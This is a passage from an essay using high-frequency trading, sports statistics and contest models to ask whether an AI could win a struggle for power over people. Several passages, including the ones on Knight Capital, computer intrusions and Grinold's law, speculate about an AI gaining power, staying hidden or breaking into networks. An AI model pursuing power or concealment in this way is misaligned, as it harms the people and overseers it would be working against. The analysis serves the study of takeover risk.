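The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Firms spent heavily on faster connections over those years. In 2010, for example, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting the trip to 8.5 milliseconds.

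The median profit stayed near 0.08 index points per contract over these years, except during the 2008 financial crisis, when it was somewhat higher. A firm with a constant reaction time of 50 milliseconds could have caught most opportunities in 2005 but almost none in 2011.

Budish and colleagues attribute the steady profit to the way exchanges handle orders, one at a time in order of arrival. Firms called market makers post prices at which they will buy or sell. When the futures price jumps, a market maker in New York tries to withdraw its old offer while other firms try to accept it. If nine other firms are competing and all are as fast as the market maker, it loses the race nine times out of ten. The race continues however fast everyone becomes, because some message still arrives first. Market makers cover these losses by charging other investors slightly more.

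Volatility affected the number of opportunities far more than competition did. Budish and colleagues added up all the futures price's movements each day, both up and down, and this total accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the daily number of opportunities. They estimated that the pair's opportunities were worth $35 million in 2005, when markets were calm, and $195 million in 2008. As in the earlier model of acting on old information, speed was more valuable when things changed faster, and the fastest firms could still profit even in the turbulence of the 2008 crisis.

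### Being first matters more than being fast

If the first firm to reach a trade makes the same profit however fast it was, a firm's speed rank should matter more than its speed in microseconds. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) tested this with records from the Swedish financial regulator that identify the firms on both sides of each trade. The study followed 16 high-frequency firms in 25 of the largest Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014.

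The researchers measured each firm's reaction time using cases where someone accepted the firm's standing offer and the firm responded with an order of its own in the same stock on the same exchange. They timed these responses and used a value close to the quickest as the firm's speed. The fastest firm's time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

The fastest firm earned about five times as much as a firm outside the top five:

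| Speed rank | Average trading revenue per day (kronor) |
|---|---|
| Fastest firm | 51,000 |
| Second to fifth | 26,300 |
| All others | 10,900 |

Once the researchers took a firm's speed rank into account, its reaction time made no detectable difference to its revenue. A firm therefore gains little from halving its reaction time if its rivals halve theirs too.

The fastest firms also earned no more per krona traded than the others, though they traded much more. If speed had helped them predict prices better, they should have earned more per krona. They seem instead to have reached more of the same opportunities.

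A well-run firm might be both fast and profitable without the speed causing the profit. Baron and colleagues tested for this using two upgrades at the main Stockholm exchange, which rents firms space for their computers close to its own (colocation). The exchange offered these customers faster connections in March 2011 and September 2012. Over the two events, three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down. Revenue rose in both groups, but more among the firms that moved up, and trading volume fell among the firms that moved down. The difference in profit per krona was not statistically significant.

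Seven firms is a very small sample, and Baron and colleagues call the result suggestive. The firms also chose whether to upgrade, so a firm with a promising new strategy may have been more willing to pay for the faster connection. Still, the result from the upgrades is consistent with the five-year comparison.

### Winning by a few millionths of a second

Most trading records contain only successful orders, so researchers can see who won a race but not who lost. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also uses the failed orders, which the British financial regulator had legally required the London Stock Exchange to supply. The data include every message about 350 companies' shares over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to accept or withdraw the same offer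 so close together that the second could not have been reacting to the first, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds. A share's races lasted a combined 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 percent of the value traded. In about 4 percent of races, the first message to reach the exchange did not win, because the exchange's computers took a randomly varying time to pass messages on.

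Six firms won 82 percent of the races and accounted for 87 percent of the losses, so they were mostly racing each other. In shares of the 100 largest companies, the most successful firm won 21 percent of races and was the first to fail in another 18 percent. Firms needed speed to compete, but among those fast enough, the outcome of any single race was partly luck.

Noise also affected what the winners had won. In about 20 percent of races, the winning trade was showing a loss one second later.

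### One losing day in 1,238

Despite this noise, a fast firm's income can be steady. Virtu, a large high-frequency trader, reported in its 2014 prospectus for a public share sale that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days (quoted in Baron and colleagues). Its chief executive has said that only 51 or 52 percent of its trades make money (mentioned in Aquilina and colleagues). Both can be true because a small advantage repeated over a very large number of trades adds up to a fairly predictable total.

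The Swedish results help us judge how unusual Virtu's claim is. Baron and colleagues calculated each firm's Sharpe ratio, which is its average profit divided by how much that profit varies, scaled to a year. Dividing this ratio by √252, since a year has about 252 trading days, gives the number of standard deviations by which the average day's profit exceeds zero. If daily profits follow a bell curve, we can then work out how often a firm should lose money.

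| Firm | Yearly Sharpe ratio | Losing days |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm in the Swedish study | 1.6 | 46% |
| Firm at the 90th percentile | 11.1 | 24% |
| Ratio needed for one loss in 1,238 days | about 50 | 0.08% |

Virtu would have needed a Sharpe ratio more than four times that of a very successful firm in Swedish shares. A firm could reach that ratio by trading in about 20 markets, each as good as the Swedish market was for that firm, if its results in each market were independent of the others. Virtu traded in many markets around the world, so the claim is believable. The calculation is rough because real profits don't follow a bell curve. Market makers tend to have a few extremely good days when prices are turbulent, and these lower the Sharpe ratio without causing losses, so a ratio well below 50 might have been enough.

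The number comes from a company that was trying to sell its shares, although false statements in a prospectus can bring lawsuits and prosecution. The company had also survived long enough to sell shares, and less successful firms don't publish such figures.

### How much of the money comes from speed?

The average race in London was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues used the relationship between race profits, trading volume and volatility to estimate that latency arbitrage was worth about £60 million a year in British shares and about $5 billion a year in shares worldwide. Depending on how they defined a race, the worldwide figure ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The estimate leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options, so the total for all markets must be higher.

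The largest trading firms take in far more than the estimated yearly prize for latency arbitrage in shares. Citadel Securities had $12.2 billion of trading revenue in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Citadel Securities nets record US$12 billion trading haul* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Jane Street took in $16.1 billion, Hudson River Trading $6.4 billion and Citadel Securities $4.3 billion, according to DAS INVESTMENT's *Citadel Securities verdient 4,3 Milliarden Dollar in drei Monaten* (2026). Their combined revenue for those three months was more than five times the yearly estimate for latency arbitrage.

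These revenues do not measure what speed is worth, because the firms trade in many kinds of market and earn much of their income by holding investments for longer or by being willing to trade when others are not. Jane Street's revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025 included gains on long-term investments.

Those longer investments went badly in the summer of 2026. Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month* (2026). The causes included its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet on AI companies, and its own bets on Asian shares. A partner wrote in an internal note about the losses that the firm's short-horizon trading seemed "more profitable than ever". The partner had an interest in reassuring colleagues, and the firm was still more than $40 billion ahead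 for the year. But the episode is consistent with an advantage that is largest over short periods and helps less in predicting what AI companies will be worth a month later.

### Can language models trade?

The programs that win these races follow fairly simple rules, which some firms build directly into computer hardware to save time. Language models are too slow to win. In the shooting-game test described earlier, the quickest one needed 0.65 seconds per decision, 65,000 times as long as the fastest Swedish firm took to react in 2014. A language model could still help write a racing program.

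An AI could still trade at a slower pace, where judgement might count for more. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for a little over two weeks in a public contest called Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent and a DeepSeek model about 5 percent. The other four lost about 30 to 63 percent, with OpenAI's GPT-5 losing the most.

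The ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best. The models could borrow to enlarge their bets, and a trader who borrows to hold ten times their own money gains or loses 30 percent when the price moves by 3 percent. With one account per model and barely two weeks of trading, a few lucky bets could have decided the order. The contest does show that a model with strong general ability can still lose heavily, as GPT-5, one of the most capable models of the time, did.

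### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, started using new software. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and that server still contained an old, unused program. When the market opened, the new instructions set off the old program, which kept sending orders to buy and sell shares even after the firm had filled the original orders.

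According to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and traded 397 million shares. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The loss was around six times what the trade between Chicago and New York is worth in a year to all the firms competing for it.

Knight's staff were watching, but the program repeated the fault faster than they could find it. They made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused the old program to start running on those servers as well. Investors rescued the firm a few days later with $400 million, and it merged with a rival the following year.

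The race for speed makes such accidents more likely. Checking an order for mistakes takes time, and firms often win these races by less than ten microseconds, so a firm that checks may lose to one that doesn't. Budish and colleagues suggest that firms would have less reason to skip checks if a tiny delay no longer made them lose the trade.

An AI that acted quickly to gain power would face the same choice between checking its actions and acting before others do. Its mistakes might also be harder to hide. A program that accidentally buys billions of dollars of shares attracts attention within minutes, and an AI that depended on secrecy might not be able to try again after being noticed.

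### Changing the rules

The races exist because exchanges trade continuously and handle orders one at a time. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as one second, and then match them all at a single price.

This would reduce the value of a small lead. If one firm is a millisecond faster than another and the auctions are a second apart, the lead matters only when news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction closes, which happens one time in a thousand. In general, an advantage of δ with an interval of τ keeps only

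δ / τ

of its former value.

Batching would also make firms compete on price. Suppose a fund is now worth $112.03, but an old offer to sell at $112.01 is still standing. In a continuous market, the first firm to accept the offer keeps the two cents per share. In an auction, several firms bid against each other until the price is close to $112.03, so the seller loses almost nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs in the London market by 17 percent.

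The formula applies only when the lead is shorter than the interval between auctions. If auctions were a second apart, a person who needs 60 seconds to react to news would still be about 59 auctions behind a program that needs one second. The exchange would have to hold auctions only once an hour to shrink the program's advantage to about 1.6 percent of its former value (59/3,600). Rules that stop a race between machines would therefore do little to help people compete with machines, and longer intervals would delay everyone who has a good reason to trade immediately.

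A rule that would end the race still has to be adopted. Many exchanges already open and close the day with batch auctions but trade continuously in between. Taiwan's stock exchange held an auction every few seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. Budish and colleagues mention that a British government report dismissed frequent batching as "unrealistic and draconian" without much explanation, and Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms that profit from the races have good reason to defend the present rules.

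Some of an AI's speed advantage would also depend on rules that other people set. If a bank holds every large transfer until the next morning, a thief who acts in a millisecond has little advantage over one who acts in an hour. But somebody has to set up such a delay before it is needed, and an AI breaking into a computer network is not on an exchange, where managers can slow everyone down.

### Why have fast traders not taken over the markets?

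Machines have traded far faster than people for about two decades, yet the firms that run them have not ended up owning everything. Critics of takeover scenarios could reasonably ask why a fast AI would do better.

One reason is that the gains from speed are small relative to the market. Latency arbitrage in London cost investors about £42 for every £1 million they traded. The estimated worldwide total of $5 billion a year is about 0.005 percent of the value of all listed shares, which is more than $100 trillion. A pension fund that holds its shares for 20 years loses slightly when it buys and again when it sells. In between, it owns part of the company and votes at its meetings, however fast other traders are.

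The profit is also limited, and a winning firm cannot increase it by reinvesting. In the trade between Chicago and New York, a firm could buy only as many shares as other traders were still offering at the old price. A firm with ten times as much money would have earned no more from the same opportunity. Faster equipment would help only until the firm was reliably first. Earlier we considered an AI that wins many small contests in a row and uses the gains from each in the next. Latency arbitrage does not work like that, mainly because the supply of out-of-date prices is limited rather than because the advantage is weak.

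Fast traders also compete with each other, but this has not spread the revenue evenly. Baron and colleagues found that a few Swedish firms kept a large share of it throughout the five years, while new entrants were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. Still, the leading firms were all fast, and each lost many races to the others.

Some fast firms now play a large role in how trading works. DAS INVESTMENT reports that Citadel Securities handles more than a third of American private investors' share trades. But brokers can send their customers' orders elsewhere, and regulators can change the firm's business with a new rule.

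Finally, these firms are trying to make money, not control governments, so their failure to take over the world is weak evidence about whether an AI could do so if it tried. Their example does show that a speed advantage can be large, lasting and profitable without giving its owner much power over slower parties.

A lead of a few hours in breaking into computers could grow in a way that a lead of a few microseconds on an exchange does not. When a software company announces a flaw and releases a fix, attackers race to use the flaw before customers install the fix. An attacker who gets into one machine may find passwords there that open ten others, and can use all of them in the next attack. Winning one race therefore makes it easier to win the next.

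## When does chance cancel a difference in skill?

In the London share races, the most successful firm won only 21 percent of the time, although it was one of the fastest traders in the world. A better competitor can lose any single contest through bad luck. How often that happens depends on the gap in skill and on how noisy the results are.

### Splitting results into skill and luck

In *Michael Mauboussin on The Paradox of Skill* (Hedge Fund Alpha, 2013), Mauboussin, an investment strategist, describes two jars of numbered cards, one for skill and one for luck. Each competitor draws a card from each jar, and their result is the sum of the two numbers. The numbers in each jar follow a bell curve, so most are close to the average.

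If luck does not depend on skill, the variances of the two jars add up. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

Var(results) = Var(skill) + Var(luck)

Martin and colleagues used this model, and they call luck's share of the total variance F. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 3 points and luck has one of 1 point. The variance of the results is 9 + 1 = 10, so luck's share is 10 percent. If the competitors become more alike and the standard deviation of skill falls to 1 point, luck's share rises to 50 percent, although the amount of luck has not changed.

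Sports results let us estimate this share. *The Role of Skill vs Luck in Team Sport Winning* looks at three seasons of English Premier League football, in which teams won 46.2 percent of their matches on average, with a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points. If all teams had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of

√(0.462 × 0.538 / 38) = 8.1 points

over a 38-match season. Luck's share of the variance is therefore 8.1²/15.5², or about 27 percent. Mauboussin had arrived at 31 percent for earlier seasons. For the NBA, the American basketball league, the two estimates are about 15 and 12 percent.

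These shares depend on the length of the season. According to SABR's *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, the standard deviation in baseball teams' wins over a 162-game season is about 9 from skill and 6.4 from luck, so luck accounts for a third of the variance. After 81 games, skill and luck contribute equally. After 16 games, luck's share would be 84 percent. This is why Mauboussin's whole-season figures make American football, with its short season, look like a game of luck. *Ludometrics (2018)* measures single matches instead and finds larger effective differences in skill between football teams than between teams in the other big American leagues.

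We can also use luck's share to judge how far to trust a past success. Suppose a baseball team wins 99 games, 18 more than the average of 81. Since about a third of the variance is luck, the best guess is that skill accounts for 12 of the 18 extra wins, and a team of the same quality would win about 93 games the next season. Most generals and political leaders have too few comparable results for anyone to make this calculation.

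### The chance of winning one contest

Suppose competitor A is better than competitor B by an amount d, and luck adds an independent random amount to each side's result, with a standard deviation of σ. A loses only if luck favours B by more than d. The difference between two independent amounts of luck has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. A's chance of winning is therefore

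P = Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a quantity with a bell-curve distribution falls less than z standard deviations above its average.

| Skill gap (d) | Chance that the better side wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2σ | 56% |
| 0.5σ | 64% |
| 1σ | 76% |
| 2σ | 92% |
| 3σ | 98% |

The earlier figures for the two shipping firms came from this formula.

Only the ratio of d to σ matters, so doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the skill gap. A gap of 0.2σ helps little in a single contest, while a gap of 3σ makes an upset rare. We therefore need to know both the noise and the size of the gap to judge who is likely to win.

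The formula assumes that each side has its own luck, but many unpredictable events affect both sides. If a storm delays two armies by three days each, it leaves their relative positions unchanged. When the two sides' luck has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

P = Φ(d / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))).

If the two sides' luck has a correlation of 0.9, a side with a 0.2σ advantage in skill wins 67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when their luck is uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it wins 92 percent of the time. Unpredictable events therefore reduce the stronger side's advantage only to the extent that they affect the competitors differently. An unforeseen pandemic or market crash may hurt everyone and still leave the stronger side ahead.

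### Single games between professional teams

Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, compared the four main American sports leagues. They converted about ten years of betting odds into estimates of each team's strength, after checking that home teams won about as often as the odds implied. The table uses their estimates to show how much an advantage is worth in one game.

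| League | Team one standard deviation above average beats an average team | Home team beats an equally good visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| American football (NFL) | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 65.9% | 62.0% |

In baseball and hockey, playing at home helps a team about as much as being one standard deviation better than its opponent. Even in basketball, the better team has a 65.9 percent chance of winning, which corresponds to a skill gap of only about 0.6 standard deviations.

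The strongest team in the data was the 2007 New England Patriots, who at their peak had about an 87 percent chance of beating an average football team. They won all 16 regular-season games and then lost the Super Bowl.

Aoki and Assunção (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, studied 198 leagues in basketball, football, volleyball and handball. They found substantial luck even in the most competitive championships, and they estimated that the weaker team wins an NBA game 36% of the time. They think luck partly explains why complex models hardly beat simple ones at predicting results. Complex models also hardly beat simple ones in the study of children's lives.

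### The paradox of skill

Professional teams are all very good, yet chance decides many of their games. A puzzle about baseball records helps to explain why.

A batting average is the share of a player's official attempts that produce a hit, so a .400 hitter gets a hit 40 percent of the time. In nine of the thirty years from 1901 to 1930, the leading batter in at least one of the two major leagues reached .400. Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941, and nobody in either league reached .400 in the decades that followed.

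The American League's overall batting average was .259 in 1911–20 and .257 in 1951–60, but the best batters had much higher averages in the earlier decade. In *Losing the Edge*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould rejected the idea that batters had become worse and suspected that players had become more alike. If so, the worst regular players should also have moved closer to the average.

Gould compared the five highest and five lowest batting averages in each league and year with the league average. In the 19th century the best batters were 91 points above it (a point is .001). The gap fell to 81 points in 1901–30 and 69 points from 1931. The worst batters also moved closer, from more than 50 points below the average to about 35, although their gap widened again in the 1970s. Gould warned that the earliest figures exaggerate the change, because luck had more influence in the short early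 seasons.

According to Baseball Prospectus' *The Myth of the Golden Age*, a .400 average was 2.7 standard deviations above that of a typical regular player in the 1920s and 3.98 above it in the 1990s. If batting averages follow a bell curve, about one player in 290 would hit .400 in a 1920s season, but only one in 29,000 in a 1990s season. Players hit .400 seven times in the 1920s and never in the 1990s.

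Mauboussin calls the general pattern the paradox of skill. When all the competitors improve and the gaps between them narrow, luck decides more of the results. *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) gives the example of two excellent tennis players with identical skill, whose matches would seem to have random winners.

We can roughly estimate the size of the effect in baseball. Mauboussin calculated that Williams was four standard deviations above average in 1941 and that an equally exceptional player would have hit .380 in 2011, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (2012). If the league average was .265 in both years, the standard deviation of batting averages fell from about 35 points to 29. Over 500 attempts, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 20 points. Luck's share of the variance would then have risen from nearly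 a third to nearly half, because differences in skill shrank while the amount of luck stayed the same.

Mauboussin also points to the men's Olympic marathon. The winning time fell by about 25 minutes between 1932 and 2008, and the gap between first and twentieth place fell from 40 minutes to 9. This shows that top runners became faster and more evenly matched, but it does not show how much luck affects the result of a race.

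### Do mutual funds show the same pattern?

Mauboussin thinks the paradox of skill also explains why so few professional investors beat the market. He calculated that the standard deviation of excess returns (returns above or below the market's) among American funds that invest in large companies fell from about 16 percent in 1967 to less than 8 percent in 2012, according to Institutional Investor's *Beating the Market Has Become Nearly Impossible*. Over about fifty years, professionals' share of trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from roughly a tenth to about nine tenths, so they now trade mostly against each other.

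The explanation is plausible, but the fall in the spread is weak evidence for it. In *Luck versus Skill in Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) used simulations to separate fund managers' skill from luck, and estimated that true skill, before expenses, has a standard deviation of about 1.25 percent a year. If the standard deviation of yearly returns is 8 percent, skill accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance.

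Convergence in skill is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall from 16 to 8 percent. If luck had contributed 8 percent throughout, skill would have needed a standard deviation of about 14 percent in 1967, so one manager in six would have had to beat the average by at least 14 percentage points a year through skill alone. Much of the fall probably came from a drop in luck's contribution, perhaps because funds held more similar shares or returns differed less from share to share. Mauboussin and Callahan report that funds' results spread out more in years when the returns on individual shares vary more.

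A working paper from the University of Maryland is better evidence because it tries to measure skill directly. According to Institutional Investor, it found that 14.4 percent of equity funds picked shares well enough to more than cover their costs before 1990, but only 0.6 percent did in 2006.

Even that decline might not show that managers have become equally skilled. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2014) measured skill by how much money a fund extracts from the market rather than by its percentage return. They found large differences between managers that lasted as long as ten years. Investors recognise better managers and give them more money, so differences in skill show up mainly in the size of funds.

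For example, Peter Lynch ran Fidelity's Magellan Fund from 1977 to 1990, and Institutional Investor reports that his gross excess return fell from about 2 percent a month in his first years to 0.2 percent a month in his last five. Meanwhile, the fund grew from about $40 million to $10 billion. Two percent of $40 million is $0.8 million a month, and 0.2 percent of $10 billion is $20 million, so his excess return in dollars rose about 25-fold even as the percentage fell.

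Lynch's advantage seems to have almost vanished if we look only at percentages. We could misjudge an AI in the same way, because a system that succeeds no more often than its rivals may be equally skilled or may be attempting harder tasks.

### Why competitors converge, and when they don't

Valuentum, an investment research firm, notes that results in professional basketball spread out as players improved. Mauboussin acknowledges this exception and connects it with wide variation among very tall players. Valuentum adds that results can also converge when players are bad. For example, children who are too weak to hit home runs will all score zero.

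Greater skill therefore does not produce convergence by itself. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Mauboussin attributed the narrowing in baseball to better training and coaching, and to recruitment from all over the world rather than only parts of the United States.

Stricter selection can make players more alike even if nobody is close to the limits of human ability. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and a league takes everyone more than one standard deviation above average, about the top sixth of candidates. The standard deviation of ability within the league is then about 0.45 times that of all candidates. If the league takes only candidates more than three standard deviations above average, about one in 740, the ratio falls to about 0.27.

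Human competitors converge in skill partly because they come from the same distribution of ability, learn from similar coaches and have similar bodies. Gould described a "right wall" of human ability, which improving players approach but cannot pass. An AI does not come from that distribution, and there is no reason to think its limits are in the same place.

### Contest success functions

Economists and political scientists often describe how strength affects the chance of victory with a contest success function. In a common version, a side with strength x that faces a side with strength y wins with probability

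P = x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r measures how decisive the contest is. If r is 0, strength makes no difference. If r is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, as in a raffle where each unit of strength buys one ticket. As r increases, the stronger side becomes more likely to win.

| Lead in strength | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 52% | 72% | 95% |
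| 50 percent | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Twice as strong | 67% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Ten times as strong | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula follows if luck multiplies each side's strength by a random factor whose logarithm follows a slightly lopsided bell curve, with r setting how much the factor varies. At r = 1, luck typically raises or lowers a side's effective strength by a factor of about 3.6. The typical change is about 14 percent at r = 10 and about 4 percent at r = 30. A 10 percent lead is therefore small compared with the effect of luck at r = 1 but large at r = 30.

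With more than two competitors, the formula gives each one a chance of winning equal to its own x^r divided by the sum of x^r for all of them. If ten parties compete for one prize and one is 10 percent stronger than each of the other nine, then at r = 10 it would beat any single rival 72 percent of the time but has only a 22 percent chance of winning the prize. *Randomness in Competitions (2012)* finds something similar in simulated sports leagues. In a league of N teams, roughly the top √N have a realistic chance of winning, so the best team in a league of 16 has about three serious rivals.

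A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals, so an AI that is slightly stronger than each of them may still be unlikely to gain one. The need to beat every rival protects people much less if only one party is strong enough to compete for control, or if every strong rival is also an AI that people do not control.

Nobody knows the right value of r for a struggle over political power, and even the form of the equation is uncertain. In the version above, only the ratio of strengths matters, so 11 units against 10 gives the same chance as 110 against 100. Some researchers use a version that depends on the difference instead:

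P = e^(sx) / (e^(sx) + e^(sy)).

With s = 0.1, a side with 11 units beats one with 10 about 52 percent of the time, while a side with 110 beats one with 100 about 73 percent of the time. If this version is right, the same percentage lead wins more often as both sides grow.

It is also unclear how much strength a given amount of intelligence produces. Barak doubted that presidents were limited by their ability to process information. If he is right, an AI could be far more intelligent than its opponents but only a few percent stronger.

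### Does material power predict who wins?

Researchers have tried to measure how strength affects the outcomes of real conflicts. They usually start with the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines a country's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and number of soldiers. They use it to calculate a capability ratio that compares the two sides.

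Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They found that the ratio did barely better than random guessing.

Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same underlying data, and it predicted the outcomes of such disputes about ten times better than the ratio did. Much of what had looked like noise was therefore what Yan and Rahal would call error from a wrong model, so the ratio's poor predictions don't show that such disputes are mostly luck or that r is close to zero. The new measure may still be far from accurate, because ten times a very small improvement can still be modest.

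Some causes of victory are also missing from the data. *Deficiency of Disparity*, which discusses the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine, argues that broad measures of national power leave out doctrine, readiness and the ability to move forces where they are needed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise describes power as very difficult to measure because it has many dimensions. More detailed military theories have not solved the problem. According to the defence scholar Stephen Biddle, whose assessment the Dupuy Institute discusses, nobody has empirically proved any of the main approaches, including the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength.

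A selection effect also makes strength seem to matter less than it does. A state that expects to lose badly will often give way before a dispute starts, so the disputes that do happen are more likely to be close, or to involve a weaker side with some advantage that the index misses. Many disputes also end without a fight to the finish, and a powerful state may use little of its strength over an issue it does not care much about.

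We therefore can't use Carroll and Kenkel's result to estimate how much chance would matter in an all-out struggle. But it does show that we can't predict winners just by comparing the usual totals of people, steel and soldiers. People's much greater material resources might not protect them from an AI, and an AI that gathered more resources than its opponents might still lose.

### Noise, ceilings and convergence

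Competitors can get similar results because chance has a large effect, because everyone has reached a ceiling on useful skill, or because the competitors have converged in skill. These causes are easy to confuse, but they have different implications for an AI that is much better than people.

If luck makes results even, a better competitor still has an advantage, but it is small compared with luck. A larger advantage would outweigh the luck.

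Chess programs show how a ceiling on performance works. When the strongest programs play each other from the normal starting position, almost every game is a draw, so organisers of computer championships make them start from unbalanced positions. The draws come from skill rather than luck, because neither program makes a mistake serious enough to lose, and a more intelligent program could not force a win against such an opponent. The same programs still beat every human player, so a ceiling prevents losses only for competitors close to it.

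Convergence evens out results because the competitors themselves are similar. The leading London trading firms, for example, had all bought similar equipment and were millionths of a second apart. Convergence ends as soon as one competitor improves and the others can't follow.

| Equalizer | Why results are even | How a much better AI could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Luck is large compared with the skill gap | By widening the gap to several times the noise |
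| Skill ceiling | Both sides make almost no costly mistakes | Only against opponents who are below the ceiling |
| Convergence | The competitors are almost equally skilled | By improving faster than its opponents |

The paradox of skill requires competitors to converge in ability, so it applies best to competition between similar AI systems. AI companies learn from each other's published work, hire each other's staff and train their models on much of the same text. If their systems stay close in ability, luck might decide which one gains the most influence. That would not help people who are far behind all of them, because chance would affect only which AI wins.

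The paradox applies much less well to an AI that keeps widening its lead over people. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by only 3½ points to 2½, a margin small enough for luck to have mattered. Programs then improved much faster than people, and within about a decade the best players had little hope of winning a match against them.

Suppose an AI in some other field starts one σ behind the best people and gains one σ on them each year. Over four years, its probability of winning a single contest would rise from 24 percent to 50, 76, 92 and then 98 percent. Chance would make the two sides roughly equal for only a short time. The parity between AI systems and superforecasters in 2026 could be such a period.

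The gap in skill can keep growing only if there is enough headroom. If a perfect player would be only 0.5σ better than the best people, even a perfect AI would win only 64 percent of single contests against them. Breaking into computer networks may offer far more headroom relative to noise than winning an election does, but nobody has measured the ratio for either. Where the ratio is small, an AI could not rely on winning any one contest, and its prospects would depend on how many contests it could enter and whether it could survive losing some.

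## What do many simultaneous actions and wider attention add?

An AI that often lost single contests could still come out ahead if it entered enough of them. Casinos make money this way. A casino wins only slightly more than half of the bets on red at roulette, so a lucky guest can beat it for an evening, but the casino almost never loses over a year.

Suppose someone makes even bets of $1 and wins each with a probability of 51 percent. After n bets, the average total profit is 0.02n dollars. The typical swing from luck grows more slowly, at about √n dollars, as in the earlier coin-tossing example. The chance of being ahead depends on the ratio of the two, which is about 0.02√n.

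| Bets | Average profit | Typical effect of luck | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 | $10 | 58% |
| 2,500 | $50 | $50 | 84% |
| 10,000 | $200 | $100 | 98% |
| 40,000 | $800 | $200 | over 99.9% |

An advantage's breadth is the number of independent decisions it applies to. The bettor in the table never gets better at betting, but breadth alone turns a nearly even chance of coming out ahead into a near certainty. The same arithmetic lets a high-frequency trading firm profit on barely half its trades yet have almost no losing days.

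### Grinold's law

Investors have a formula for this. In 1989, Richard Grinold proposed what he called the fundamental law of active management:

IR = IC × √BR.

The information ratio (IR) is an investor's average return above the market's, divided by how much that extra return varies. The information coefficient (IC) measures skill as the correlation between the investor's forecasts and the outcomes, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect foresight. Breadth (BR) is usually the number of independent bets in a year.

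The 51 percent bettor has an IC of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. With 10,000 bets a year, the information ratio is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, the same ratio of profit to luck as in the table.

Because breadth enters as a square root, skill counts for more. Someone with half the skill needs four times as many bets to be equally reliable. But enough breadth can make up for a lack of skill. A person who is right 60 percent of the time and makes 100 bets a year has an information ratio of 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as the 51 percent bettor. An AI could therefore be much worse than a person at each decision and still be as sure of finishing ahead, although it would earn only a tenth as much per dollar bet.

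The law is hard to apply mainly because it counts only independent bets. Someone who buys shares in 500 oil companies because they expect the oil price to rise has made close to one bet. In *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha*, Kraut, Michaud and Michaud (2005) criticise the belief that the information ratio keeps rising as a fund adds more shares. They show that the ratio has an upper limit when returns depend on a few common factors.

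Skill can also vary over time. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes replacing Grinold's formula with average skill divided by the standard deviation of skill. Suppose the bettor's IC averages 0.02 but rises or falls by about 0.02 from one year to the next, for all bets at once. With 10,000 bets a year, the information ratio is about 0.9 instead of 2, and more bets cannot raise it above 1.

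Finally, a party has to be able to act on its judgements. The CFA Institute, which certifies investment professionals, teaches a fuller version of the fundamental law of active management that allows for constraints on what a manager may do. In its usual form, a constraint that halves the link between judgements and actions also halves the information ratio, the same reduction as losing three quarters of the bets. An AI that had to stay hidden would be constrained in this way and would probably pass up many good opportunities.

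### 120,000 hands of poker

It can take many hands of poker to reveal an advantage. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. It lost by about $730,000 in chips, but its developers called the result a statistical tie because luck could have produced the gap.

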